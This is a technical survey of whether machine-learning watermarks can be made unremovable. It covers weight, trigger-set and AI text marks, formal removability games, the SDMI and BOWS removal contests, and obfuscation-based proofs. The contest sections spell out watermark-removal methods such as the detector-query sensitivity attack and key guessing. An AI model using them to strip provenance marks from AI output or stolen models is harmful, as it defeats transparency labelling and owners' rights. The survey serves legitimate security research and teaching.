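# Limits on unremovable watermarks in machine learning models

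## What an unremovable watermark would have to promise

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to fit data. Training a good model takes a lot of data and computing time, but copying one takes only a file transfer. A model watermark is a hidden, testable mark that an owner places in the weights, in the model's behaviour or in everything the model produces, to show later where a model or text came from. People had long watermarked images, audio and video when Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to trained models, hoping to protect the rights of those who share or sell them. More recently, the aim has often been to label text. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that new versions of its model Claude would watermark their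 text to meet European transparency rules, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026).

A watermark that anyone can remove is of little use against a thief. A watermark is unremovable if no attacker within stated limits can produce a useful model or output on which the detector no longer finds the mark. No watermark could meet this definition without limits on the attacker.

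### Three places for a mark

Uchida and colleagues hid a string of bits in the weights of an image classifier. They averaged the filters of one layer into a list of 576 numbers and drew a secret random matrix with one row for each bit. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each number in the list by the matching entry of that bit's row and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. To write the bits, the owner adds a penalty to the training objective that grows when the sums have the wrong sign. Large networks have many almost equally good settings of the weights, so the penalty only has to steer training towards one that encodes the message. With 256 bits embedded, the network misclassified 7.97% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked network. Reading the mark requires white-box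 access, meaning access to the weights.

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) put the watermark in the model's behaviour. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random label, such as "automobile", and mixed two of the images into every batch of training data. Secret inputs like these, with prearranged unusual answers, are called a trigger set. The marked CIFAR-10 network gave the arranged answer on all 100 images, while an unmarked network did so on 7%, roughly what chance would give with ten classes. The owner needs only black-box access to test a suspect model, which means sending inputs and looking at the outputs.

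A mark can also sit in the text a model writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would fit. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that starts "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" work about equally well. An unmarked model chooses between them using a random number. A marked model derives its randomness from a secret key, and over many such choices this creates a pattern that anyone with the key can test for. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that the method builds on SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published. The explainer from Every illustrates the test with invented figures. In a paragraph with eight swappable words, seven agree with the key if the model used it, and four agree by chance if it didn't. Eight words would be far too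 few in practice, because an unmarked paragraph would score seven or more about 3.5% of the time if each agreement were a fair coin flip. The method also can't mark a word when only one continuation is right, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called".

### Keys, detectors and two ways to cheat

A watermarking scheme needs ways to generate keys, embed the mark and detect it, wherever the mark sits. Detection requires private information in a secret-key scheme, while anyone can run the detector in a public one. Claude's text watermark uses a secret key, so most people cannot test for it. Stellman (2026) explains why AI companies tightly control detectors and keys in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

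Adi and colleagues' scheme falls in between. The owner keeps a marking key, which consists of the trigger images and their labels, and publishes a verification key made of cryptographic commitments. A commitment hides its contents and prevents the owner from changing them later. Publishing the commitments early matters because otherwise a cheat could record how someone else's model labels any set of images and present those images and labels as a trigger set. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitments before a judge. Anyone who sees the contents can then retrain the model on those images and erase the mark, so the basic version works only with a judge who keeps the secret. For repeated public proofs, Adi and colleagues sketch an interactive protocol in which the commitments stay unopened.

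A detector that labeled everything as marked would make removal impossible, but it would be useless. Definitions therefore limit the false positive rate, the chance that the detector reports a mark in content that never carried it. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) fixes a prompt and a response first and then takes the chance over the random draw of the key, so the definition needs no assumption about how people write. Even an odd student essay will rarely match the key, because the student wrote it without knowing the key. The acceptable rate depends on the use. At a rate of 1%, a professor who tested a thousand honest essays would wrongly accuse about ten students.

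An attacker can also cheat by setting every weight to zero, which, as Adi and colleagues note, removes any watermark but makes the model useless. A quality function, which scores how good a model or an output is, rules this out. Adi and colleagues use accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Zhang and colleagues grade each response from 0 to 1 on how well it answers its prompt. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (2026) uses a statistical condition. When attackers run a marked sample through the generator again, the new samples must still follow the required output distribution.

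The choice of score can determine whether an attack on a watermark counts as successful. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for someone who wants to pass off a watermarked essay, a different essay that would earn the same grade works as well as a paraphrase. If the score measured closeness to the original text, an attacker who used a different essay would fail.

### Efficient attackers and negligible chances

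An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible key, so cryptographers state their guarantees in terms of a number n, the security parameter, which can be thought of as the length of the key. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with n, say as n² or n⁵, which rules out trying all 2ⁿ keys. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and one over any other power of n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. If an attack has a negligible chance of success, an efficient attacker who repeats it as often as time allows still has only a negligible chance of succeeding. These definitions don't determine how safe a particular key length is, which requires working out the constants.

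Cryptographers also assume that the attacker knows the whole method and lacks only the key. *PURA* (2026) describes a text watermark that carries several bits and specifies the attacker that the watermark should withstand. This attacker knows the algorithm but cannot search the key space in polynomial time, and has no detector oracle, meaning any channel that reveals whether the detector still finds the mark. *PURA* distinguishes an attacker who edits blindly from one who uses open models, collections of marked text and knowledge of the scheme to aim the edits. The verifier should recover the bits in both cases as long as enough of the evidence survives the editing.

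That last condition makes it what Zhang and colleagues call a weak watermark, which resists a listed or bounded set of changes, such as a limited number of edits, whereas a strong one resists every change that preserves quality. Uchida and colleagues also worked from a list, which consisted of fine-tuning (further training on new data) and compression. Their mark was still complete after they pruned 65% of the parameters, but this is little evidence that it would survive other kinds of attack.

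### Three definitions of removal

Researchers usually define "removal" with a removability game, in which the attacker gets marked content and wins by returning good content without the mark. Zhang and colleagues define the game for single outputs, and Adi and colleagues define it for classifiers. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) defines it for any content that can be written as a list of real numbers, and applies it to language model weights.

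| | What the attacker receives | Limit on running time | What counts as winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | The marked model, the verification key, and an oracle that returns the correct label for any input | Polynomial; in the proof, also far less than training takes | A model about as accurate as the unmarked original, on which verification fails |
| Zhang and colleagues | A prompt and one marked response to it | "Efficient" in a sense that depends on context | A response of at least the same quality that the detector does not flag |
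| Christ and colleagues | The marked content, for instance a model's weights | Polynomial | Unmarked content whose quality loss, relative to the unmarked original, stays within a set limit |

Zhang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker than Adi and colleagues do. In Adi and colleagues' game, the attacker holds the whole model and can have any input labelled correctly. Zhang and colleagues' attacker needs, at minimum, only to send queries to the marked model and do ordinary computation, without its weights or training data. Adi and colleagues wanted a guarantee, which is stronger when it holds against a more capable attacker. Zhang and colleagues chose a weak attacker because they wanted to show that strong watermarks are impossible, and that result is more convincing if even a poorly equipped attacker succeeds.

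Zhang and colleagues require a successful attack to work, with at least a stated probability, for every model in the class and on every prompt. The highest success rate one can expect is one minus the false positive rate, because the detector will sometimes flag even a clean response. The absence of a successful attack would not show that a scheme is secure, since failing on a single prompt is enough to disqualify an attack. They describe resistance to such attacks as necessary but not sufficient for security. The other two games allow the attacker only a negligible chance of winning, which is the guarantee an owner would want.

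The games also differ in whether attackers can check their own work. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker grade candidate responses and throw away the bad ones. Christ and colleagues define quality as closeness to an original that the attacker never sees, so an attacker who has altered the weights cannot use that measure to tell whether the result is still acceptable. This assumption favours the defender, and I expect it to hold less well in practice, where an attacker can run the altered model and read what it writes.

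### Removal as a decision problem

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (September 2026), Wurm formulates the problem without running times or probabilities, asking only whether a clean equivalent of a marked network exists. An instance consists of a network N, a region A of ordinary inputs bounded by linear inequalities, a finite list of trigger inputs outside A with N's answers to them, and a whole number s. The question is whether some network N′ with at most s nodes computes exactly the same outputs as N everywhere in A but gives a different answer to at least one trigger.

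Wurm proves that this problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, provided that the nodes compute piecewise linear functions and the weights of N′ are fractions of polynomial length. The better-known class NP contains questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Σ₂ᴾ is one level higher and contains questions of the form "is there an object that passes a quick check against every possible challenge?" In this problem, the object is N′ and the challenges are the inputs in A. Wurm's proof gives a procedure that guesses N′, uses an equivalence checker to test whether it matches N on A, and then runs it on the triggers.

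Wurm conjectures that the problem is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete, meaning at least as hard as any other problem in the class. Neither a proof nor a way to drop the restriction on the weights has been found. Until completeness is proved, the result gives only an upper bound on the difficulty of removal, and an owner seeking assurance needs a lower bound. Even completeness would concern only the worst case, and many instances could still be easy. The formulation is more useful for showing the limits of testing. Owners usually validate a watermark by checking that it survives fine-tuning, pruning and similar attacks. Each failed attack rules out only one candidate N′, and an equivalence checker can likewise judge only the candidate it is given.

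Removal can be hard only if the size limit s holds N′ to about the size of N or less. A trigger outside A violates at least one of the inequalities that bound A, say a·x ≤ b. An added node that computes max(0, a·x − b) is zero throughout A and positive at the trigger. In a network whose nodes all compute functions of this kind (ReLU nodes), one extra node per later hidden layer can carry this value to the output, where it changes the answer on the trigger without changing any answer in A. If s allows that many extra nodes, removal is always possible.

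### The attacker who trains a new model

Suppose the attacker sets the marked model aside, gathers data and trains a new model. The new model may be just as good, and the detector will almost certainly not find the mark in it, because the limit on false positives covers models trained without the key or anything derived from it. Adi and colleagues' unmarked CIFAR-10 network classified 93.42% of test images correctly, against 93.81% for the network they marked during training. The unmarked network failed the trigger test, so an attacker who had trained it would have won the game. Better marking cannot prevent this attack, because the attacker doesn't use the marked model.

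A scheme can satisfy a definition of unremovability only if the definition excludes this attacker by assuming that attackers have limited computing time, data or knowledge.

Adi and colleagues chose computing time. They mention that one could instead allow unlimited computation and ration access to correct labels, or mix the two. But polynomial time alone does not do the job. In their formal model the training algorithm itself runs in polynomial time and needs only the labelling oracle, which the attacker also has. Taken literally, then, an attacker can win their game by training. They close the gap in the proof, where they assume that the attacker's time t is far below what training takes and that no algorithm can produce an accurate model within t. (Głuch and colleagues also limit running time, in a later definition with four parts.)

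The proof supposes that an attacker could remove the mark in time t. It then replaces the sealed envelopes in the verification key, one after another, with envelopes that hold an unrelated trigger set. Since nobody can see inside the envelopes, the attack must work equally well after the swap, so the verification key was no help. The next step uses a property that Adi and colleagues call persistency, under which any procedure that strips the triggers from a marked model in time t would also turn an arbitrary model, even a useless one, into an accurate model in time t. That amounts to training within t, which the assumption rules out. The argument is sound, but it depends almost entirely on persistency, which is close to assuming that removal is as hard as training. Adi and colleagues assume persistency in the theorem and support it for real networks with fine-tuning experiments.

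Christ and colleagues limit what the attacker knows. In their game, the owner draws the original content from a probability distribution whose spread represents the attacker's uncertainty. If only one original were possible and the attacker knew it, the attacker could return that unmarked original with no loss of quality. Their theorem therefore assumes that, to an attacker who has seen the marked weights, the original weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the marked ones. They explain that some limit is needed because an attacker who knows enough to train a comparable model can ignore the marked one.

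Zhang and colleagues worried that an impossibility result would be trivial if the attacker could write equally good text without help. They therefore set aside an earlier claim by Sato and colleagues, whose attacker has unlimited time and can sample from the original unmarked model. Their own attack uses T5-XL to rewrite short passages of text from a larger, marked model, Llama-2-7B. As a control, they had T5-XL write 40 texts by itself. GPT-4, acting as judge, strongly preferred the marked model's version every time, so the attacker could not have got the same result without the marked text.

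Wurm's formulation excludes almost all retrained networks by requiring exact equality. A retrained network may be as accurate as N, but it will hardly ever agree with N on every input in A.

"Unremovable" therefore always means "unremovable by an attacker who lacks a particular thing", and whether real attackers lack it can change even if the watermark doesn't. The assumption that attackers have limited computing time becomes less realistic as training gets cheaper. Limits on their knowledge matter less once somebody else releases a comparable model without a watermark, because a thief who can download that model has no reason to attack the marked one.

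## The music industry's watermark challenge and earlier attacks on media marks

In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to remove its watermarks. SDMI wanted music players to check each song for a hidden mark before accepting it, so anyone who bought a player would also own a detector. The consortium had published very little about how its marks worked.

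### Three weeks with four watermarks

The challenge ran from September 15 to October 8 and covered six technologies, four of which were watermarks. For each watermark, SDMI supplied three two-minute clips: a clean song, the same song with the mark, and a different song with the mark, which was the target. Participants had to return a version of the target that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. They could submit attempts to an online oracle, which reported only whether an attempt met both conditions. SDMI provided no documentation and no software for embedding or detecting the marks.

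A team from Princeton and Rice universities defeated all four, as Craver, McGregor and colleagues describe in *Reading Between the Lines* (2001). They began by comparing the clean and marked versions of the same song. For technology C, the difference was short bursts of sound around 1,350 Hz. Filtering that narrow band out of the target song removed the mark, and so did shifting the pitch by about a quarter tone. Technology B had left gaps in the spectrum near 2,800 and 3,500 Hz, which the team filled with random values. For technology F, they varied the timing of the music by at most 0.6 milliseconds.

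The team defeated Technology A before they understood how it worked. They measured how the mark had altered the frequencies in each short stretch of the clean song and reversed the same alteration in the target, and the oracle accepted the result. When they studied the mark more closely, they found pairs of faint echoes that changed rapidly over time. They then searched for patents on such a scheme and found one awarded to Aris, a company that had since become part of Verance, so much of the supposedly secret method was already public. With a hint from the patent, they worked out that the delays of the echoes followed a pattern, which seemed to repeat every 16 frames, each a fiftieth of a second long.

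SDMI's expert listeners, the "golden ears", passed both attacks on technology C. Whether the other attacks harmed the sound too much remained in dispute, though Craver and colleagues were confident they could refine those attacks with more marked music. In other respects, the challenge was harder than piracy would have been. A pirate could have taken a player apart and would have had no three-week deadline. The marks probably had a robust part that survives compression and a fragile part that doesn't, so that players could reject songs that someone had compressed and shared. A pirate could have fooled a player just as well by repairing the fragile part as by removing the robust one, but the challenge's oracles did not accept repair as a solution.

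SDMI offered a small cash payment to successful participants who agreed to keep their findings confidential. The team declined and planned to present its paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On April 9, Matthew Oppenheim of the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to Edward Felten, one of the Princeton researchers. *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, an article in Stereophile magazine, quotes his warning that disclosure could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against circumventing copy protection. On April 26, Felten (2001) told the workshop that the team was withdrawing the paper because the association, the SDMI Foundation and Verance had threatened to sue.

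On June 6, the researchers, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked a court to rule that they had a constitutional right to publish. An improved version of the paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium that August. The threat delayed formal publication by four months but didn't keep the methods secret, because a website was already offering the full text in the spring.

### Recovering a key from yes-or-no answers

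Craver and colleagues had a clean song to compare with its marked version. An attacker who has only marked content and a detector can use the sensitivity attack, which was known by then. Westfeld (2006), in *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, credits the attack to Cox and Linnartz (1997). Linnartz and van Dijk published *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images* in 1998.

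The attack is easiest to follow for a correlation detector. This detector treats the content as a list x of n numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and uses a secret list w of the same length. It computes the inner product x·w = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ and reports a mark if the result exceeds a threshold t. The attacker knows neither w nor t, but has a marked image y and can submit any image to the detector.

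The attacker first looks for an image on the boundary between "marked" and "unmarked". Blending y with enough of a flat grey image makes the mark undetectable, so the attacker tests the halfway blend and then keeps halving the interval that contains the crossing point. After 20 queries, the attacker knows the crossing point to about one part in a million. The image at that point, b, has b·w almost exactly equal to t.

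Next, the attacker adds a small amount δ to a single pixel i of b and queries the detector. The change shifts the inner product by δwᵢ. If the detector still reports a mark, wᵢ is positive; otherwise it is negative or zero. One query per pixel therefore gives the sign of every entry of w, as long as b is close enough to the boundary for a shift of δwᵢ to change the detector's output.

To find the size of each wᵢ as well, the attacker starts slightly inside the marked region, where the inner product exceeds t by a small margin m. Changing pixel i in the direction that weakens the mark flips the detector's answer once the change reaches m/|wᵢ|. The attacker finds that point by halving again, which takes about ten queries per pixel for three-digit accuracy. The margin m is unknown but the same for every pixel, so the attacker learns w up to an overall scale.

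The attacker can then remove the mark by subtracting a growing multiple of the estimated w from y until the detector stops reporting it. No other direction works with a smaller change, because a change of length L can lower the inner product by at most L times the length of w. An attacker who has found only the signs of w's entries can move every pixel by an equal amount against the sign of its entry. This requires a change about 25% longer if the entries follow a bell curve.

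Recovering the signs of w takes about n queries, and recovering w to k binary digits per entry takes about kn, so the number of queries grows linearly with the dimension. An attacker who wants all of w can't do much better, because each answer gives at most one bit and w contains n independent signs. The attack still takes far fewer queries than trying all 2ⁿ combinations of signs, because the inner product is a sum and the attacker can test each term separately. An efficient attacker with unlimited use of such a detector will therefore always win the removability game, however long the key is.

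Kalker and colleagues studied a variant that changes all the pixels at once. The attacker adds random patterns to the boundary image, reverses the patterns that destroy the mark, and then averages all the patterns. The random parts cancel, and the average lines up with w. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) uses the law of large numbers to prove that one of Kalker's algorithms converges. For a fixed accuracy, the number of patterns must again grow in proportion to n.

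### The first BOWS contest

In December 2005, the European research network ECRYPT opened the Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) contest, a public test of these attacks. The organisers posted three watermarked greyscale images of 512 × 512 pixels and an online detector. They kept the algorithm secret for the first three months, then made it public for another three.

The measure of damage was peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale in decibels on which higher numbers mean a smaller change. An entry had to stay above 30 dB, about the level produced by changing every pixel by 8 of 255 grey levels. Making the changes a tenth as large raises the PSNR by 20 dB.

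At first, the organisers allowed 40 queries a day from each internet address. At that rate, one query for each of the 262,144 pixels would take about 18 years. In January they raised the limit to 5,000, and in late March they lowered it to 3,000.

Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007), in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, describe how they won the secret phase. They submitted severely damaged images to see which kinds of damage the mark survived. It was still detectable in one at 3.956 dB, and the results suggested that the watermark used a common method of splitting images into 8 × 8 blocks of frequencies. With dozens of queries, they narrowed the mark's location down to 12 numbers per block, or 49,152 per image. They then found that amplifying four of these numbers destroyed the mark in one image. Le Guelvouit, Furon and Cayre (2008), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*,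 explain that the mark was fragile because the detector decoded a whole message and reported a mark only if the message matched a reference, so changing a single bit prevented detection.

Westfeld won the open phase with a sensitivity attack, though the first attempt failed. For 308 of the 4,096 numbers tested, both raising and lowering the number removed the mark, which cannot happen at the boundary of a simple correlation detector. Westfeld suspected that the decoder in effect randomised the boundary, a defence others had proposed against this attack. Westfeld got around it by starting again from a handful of numbers known to break the mark and adding others only where they reduced the total change. The final images differed from the marked ones by at most 4 grey levels at any pixel, and about 95% of pixels did not change.

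Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, guessed the key instead. They did not compete because one of them sat on the contest's steering committee, but they used only public information. They ran a published version of the decoder on all three images, trying keys until the three decoded messages agreed. After nine days on a shared computer with two processors, key number 7168 gave "BOWS*" for every image. With the key, they could run the detector locally as often as they liked, and they used it to test a sensitivity attack that assumes nothing about the algorithm. They also report the results of Earl, a contest participant who designed a sensitivity attack to use few queries.

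| Attack on the BOWS images | Detector queries | PSNR of the cleaned images |
|---|---|---|
| Craver, Atakli and Yu | Dozens to work out the design, then more to remove the mark | 39.22 dB on average |
| Earl | Slightly over 1,500 | About 35 to 38 dB |
| Westfeld | About 100,000 per image | 57.05 to 60.74 dB |
| Comesaña and Pérez-González, guessed key | Local search over keys | 53.5 to 56.9 dB |
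| Comesaña and Pérez-González, sensitivity attack | Unlimited local queries | 56.3 to 58.2 dB |

Earl's result matters most for anyone hoping to protect a mark by limiting queries. The linear growth applies to the number of queries needed to learn all of w, but removing the mark with tolerable damage took far fewer queries than there were pixels. An attacker limited to 40 queries a day could make 1,500 in less than six weeks.

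The scoring also excluded some simple attacks. Westfeld removed the mark by rotating the images roughly 0.2 to 0.5 degrees. The rotation is hard to see, but it moves nearly every pixel, so the images scored below 30 dB. Like the timing attack on SDMI's technology F, it works by misaligning the content with the detector.

### A contest mark that lasted

For a second contest, BOWS-2, Furon and Bas designed a mark called *Broken Arrows* (2008) with these attacks in mind. The detector projects an image onto secret directions and checks whether the result falls inside one of several secret cones. The embedder moves the image into the nearest cone, as far from the edge as it can.

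*Fraternal Twins* (2017), which compares attacks on watermarks with attacks on machine learning, describes three episodes of the BOWS-2 contest with progressively stronger attackers. Participants first had three images and 30 queries a day. The organisers then removed the query limit, and finally they released the algorithm and 10,000 images carrying the same mark. According to a later paper in the digital library of the optics society SPIE, the mark was very robust in the first episode, but the later ones exposed security flaws. Westfeld's *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009) describes a way around the system's defences against sensitivity attacks.

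Broken Arrows still performs well, however, against attackers with few queries. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) compared it with two recent neural-network marks, Videoseal and TrustMark. They marked 200 photographs at an equal strength of 42 dB and gave an attack 2,000 yes-or-no queries per image. To succeed on every image, the attack had to distort images marked with Broken Arrows nearly 15 dB more than those carrying the newer marks. Attackers with full access to the neural detectors could erase the newer marks with changes near 60 dB, too small to survive rounding to whole grey levels. Even attackers who held the key to Broken Arrows needed changes of around 40 dB, slightly larger than those made to embed the mark.

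Gesny and Giboulot attribute the difference to the shape of the detection region. A neural detector learns from a finite set of examples, which leaves blind spots where a tiny change to an image changes the result. A cone has no such blind spots, and the owner can calculate how far a marked image lies from the cone's edge.

This makes Broken Arrows durable but not unremovable. An attacker with the key can still remove the mark with a 40 dB change, which is hard to notice. The test's 2,000 queries are a fiftieth of the number Westfeld used on each image in the first contest. Passing an image through a neural network that compresses and redraws it damaged Broken Arrows more than the newer marks. Gesny and Giboulot did not test rotations or crops. Broken Arrows is also a research scheme, so its record can't show how well it would resist pirates with money at stake.

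### From songs to models

SDMI's central difficulty was that its music players had to detect the mark in customers' homes, so every buyer would have had a detector they could use without a daily limit. The owner of a model can keep the detector private and run it only on suspect models or texts, so a thief cannot learn from its results. Companies that open detectors for AI text or images to the public give up some of this advantage.

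Some model marks depend on that advantage. Uchida and colleagues, for instance, read each bit from the weights using a correlation detector with n = 576. A thief who could submit altered weights and see one of the bits would need only about 600 queries to learn the signs of that bit's secret row.

The danger that one person's break will help everyone else applies to models in almost the same way. Comesaña and Pérez-González point out that once an attacker has found a key, they can clean every item marked with it, or forge the mark, with almost no extra effort. Likewise, if one person strips a model's mark and posts the weights, everyone else can use the unmarked copy. An owner who marks all of a model's output with one key also gives attackers a large supply of examples with the same secret, as they had at the end of BOWS-2. Separate keys for separate models or customers would limit the damage.

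In another respect, a model thief has more freedom than a music pirate. The pirate can make only small changes, because the song must stay recognisable. A stolen model only has to work well, and its weights can change a great deal without making it worse. For example, a thief can reorder the nodes of a hidden layer along with their connections. Every output stays the same, but the weights are no longer in the positions the detector checks, much as a slight rotation misaligned the BOWS images. The owner may be able to restore the order by comparing the stolen model with the original. Still, a guarantee like that of Broken Arrows, based on the distance between marked and cleaned content, means little for weights unless large changes to them also make the model worse.

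## Watermarking programs: an impossibility proof and an exception for cryptographic functions

Program obfuscation is a much more thorough version of reordering a network's hidden nodes. An obfuscator is a compiler that makes a program's code unintelligible without changing the function it computes. Since a trained network is a program, a general method for removing watermarks from programs would work on models too.

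In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first published in 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012) gave some of the earliest rigorous definitions of a program watermark. In their version, a marking algorithm uses a secret key to embed a message in a program, and an extraction algorithm reads the message back with a negligible false positive rate. The marked program must compute exactly the same function as the original, and an attacker must be unable to remove the message without changing that function.

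### Weakening the promise

The last requirement is hard to state well because no watermark can protect certain functions. If an attacker can work out a function completely by querying the program, they can write a new, unmarked program for it. Barak and colleagues tried to exclude these cases by comparing an attacker who has the marked code with one who can only send inputs to the program and see the outputs. A scheme meets the requirement if the first attacker is hardly more likely than the second to produce an unmarked program for the same function.

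Even this is impossible if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Most of cryptography assumes that they do. Barak and colleagues constructed a family of programs that nobody can reconstruct from queries, but whose source code anyone can recover from any program that behaves identically. A thief who has a marked version can therefore recover the unmarked original. The construction relies on the fact that anyone who has a program's code can give that code to the program as input.

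To answer the objection that these programs are contrived and nobody needs to watermark them, Barak and colleagues greatly weakened the requirement. For each attacker, the scheme needs only one program and one message on which the attacker fails with noticeable probability. A scheme could meet this requirement even if every attacker succeeded 99% of the time. They called this "occasional" watermarking and proved that it cannot coexist with an efficient form of what they named indistinguishability obfuscation.

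### How obfuscation removes the mark

An indistinguishability obfuscator transforms programs so that if two of them have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than a negligible advantage.

A slow obfuscator shows why this threatens watermarks. Given a program, it lists all programs of the same size in alphabetical order and returns the first one that computes the same function. The result depends only on the function and the size, so nothing else about the original code survives, including a mark. This search takes far too long for programs of realistic size. An efficient obfuscator may return different programs for marked and unmarked versions with the same size and function, but no efficient detector can use the differences to find the mark.

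For the proof, let C be the original program and M the marked version, which contains the message m.

1. Add gates that do nothing to C until it is as long as M, and call the result P. This padding is needed because the obfuscator's promise covers only programs of equal size. Barak and colleagues also assume that the length of a marked program depends only on the lengths of the original, the message and the key.
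2. M and P now have the same size and compute the same function. No efficient algorithm can tell the obfuscated M from the obfuscated P.
3. Nobody used the watermarking key to make P or to obfuscate it. The extraction algorithm therefore finds m in the obfuscated P with only negligible probability.
4. Suppose that the extraction algorithm found m in the obfuscated M 1% of the time. Running it would then be a way to tell the two obfuscated programs apart, which contradicts step 2.
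5. The extraction algorithm therefore almost never finds m in the obfuscated M, although that program computes exactly what M does.

The thief only has to run the obfuscator once on the stolen program, and doesn't need the key, a detector oracle, or the C and P used in the proof. The owner can't prevent the attack by obfuscating the marked program before release, since the proof allows any marking algorithm, including one that ends with obfuscation. The proof does require the extraction algorithm to be efficient, because the obfuscator works only against efficient tests.

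For models, the theorem covers marks that change no output, such as a message that the owner encodes in the order of the hidden nodes. It doesn't cover Adi and colleagues' trigger set. An obfuscated copy of their network would still give the assigned answers to all 100 abstract images, because obfuscation preserves every output, including wrong answers. Embedding Uchida and colleagues' mark changes the network's outputs slightly, so the proof doesn't apply directly. But obfuscation might still prevent detection, because their detector averages the filters of a particular layer, and an obfuscated network might have no recognisable layers or filters.

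### The state of obfuscation

When Barak and colleagues proved their result, nobody knew how to build an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) constructed one whose security follows from four assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. The first, learning with errors (LWE), is that systems of linear equations are hard to solve when each equation contains a small random error. The second, learning parity with noise, concerns similar equations in which most are exact and a few are completely wrong. The third concerns bilinear maps, a tool from elliptic-curve cryptography. The fourth is that there is a generator that stretches a short random string into a longer random-looking one, even though each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. According to an article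 from the University of Washington's Allen School (2020), one of the paper's main contributions is a new way to combine this kind of generator with learning parity with noise.

All four problems must remain hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. A quantum computer would break the assumption about bilinear maps, and *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026) reports that no replacement from well-founded assumptions is known. The other candidates use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions and also underlie LWE. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), all of these candidates need new assumptions, many of which researchers have broken.

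This weakness poses only a limited risk to a thief. The obfuscator has to fool the owner's detector, and the owner would need a quantum computer to exploit the weakness.

Running time is the larger obstacle. Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation*, estimates that the provably secure constructions take more than λ¹⁰ steps, or 10²⁰ when λ = 100. The security parameter λ is usually 100 or 120. A newer construction, Diamond iO, is much faster but depends on less tested assumptions, and Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, judges it still infeasible.

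The formal definition of an efficient attacker allows λ¹⁰ because it is a polynomial. If the four assumptions hold, nobody can prove that a mark that exactly preserves the model's function withstands every polynomial-time attacker. However, no thief today can carry out the attack, and the cleaned model would be too slow to be worth stealing. An owner could still hope for a guarantee against attackers with realistic computing power, but would have to prove it by other means.

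### One altered answer among 2¹²⁸

The proof fails if the marked program may differ from the original on even a single input. M and P then compute different functions, so the obfuscator's guarantee does not cover them. Barak and colleagues noticed this and suggested that obfuscation might even help the owner, who could change the program's output on a random input, then obfuscate the program to hide the change.

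In 2016, Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues used this idea to watermark pseudorandom functions in *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*. A pseudorandom function F has a secret key k, and without k nobody can efficiently distinguish its outputs from random strings, even after seeing many of them. Encryption and authentication systems use such functions. If the function is puncturable, the holder of k can also make a restricted key that works on every input except a chosen x*. The value F(k, x*) still looks random to anyone who has only the restricted key.

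In the basic design, the owner keeps a list of secret test inputs. To mark a program for F(k, ·), the owner runs it on the test inputs and uses a secret procedure to turn the answers into a random-looking pair (x*, y*). The marked program returns y* on input x* and the correct value F(k, x) on every other input. The owner obfuscates this program before releasing it.

To check a suspect program, the owner runs it on the same test inputs, derives x* and y* again from the answers, and checks whether the program returns y* on x*. The owner does not need to know in advance which key the program contains. If outputs are 128 bits long, an unrelated program would return y* on x* with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸. If inputs are also 128 bits long, an honest user will practically never come across the one altered answer.

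A thief could remove the mark by changing the answer at x*, whether to the correct one or to another. The code contains x*, so the owner has to be sure that the thief can't find it. The proof replaces the marked program with a series of others, and an efficient thief can't tell any of them from the one before.

The argument starts with the obfuscated program that returns y* on x* and otherwise uses the full key k. The first step replaces k with the restricted key that fails at x*. The program never used its key on x*, so its behaviour does not change, and obfuscation hides the replacement. The second step replaces y* with the correct value F(k, x*). Both values look like random strings to someone who has only the restricted key. The program now computes F correctly on every input, so obfuscation also hides the last step, which replaces it with an ordinary program for F padded to the same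 size.

The ordinary program contains no information about x*, so a thief who received it could change the answer at x* only by luck, with a probability equal to the share of inputs whose answers the thief changes. The thief can do only negligibly better with the real marked program, because otherwise the thief's success would reveal which program they had received. The property of obfuscation that protects this mark, which changes one answer, is the same one that erases any mark that leaves every answer unchanged.

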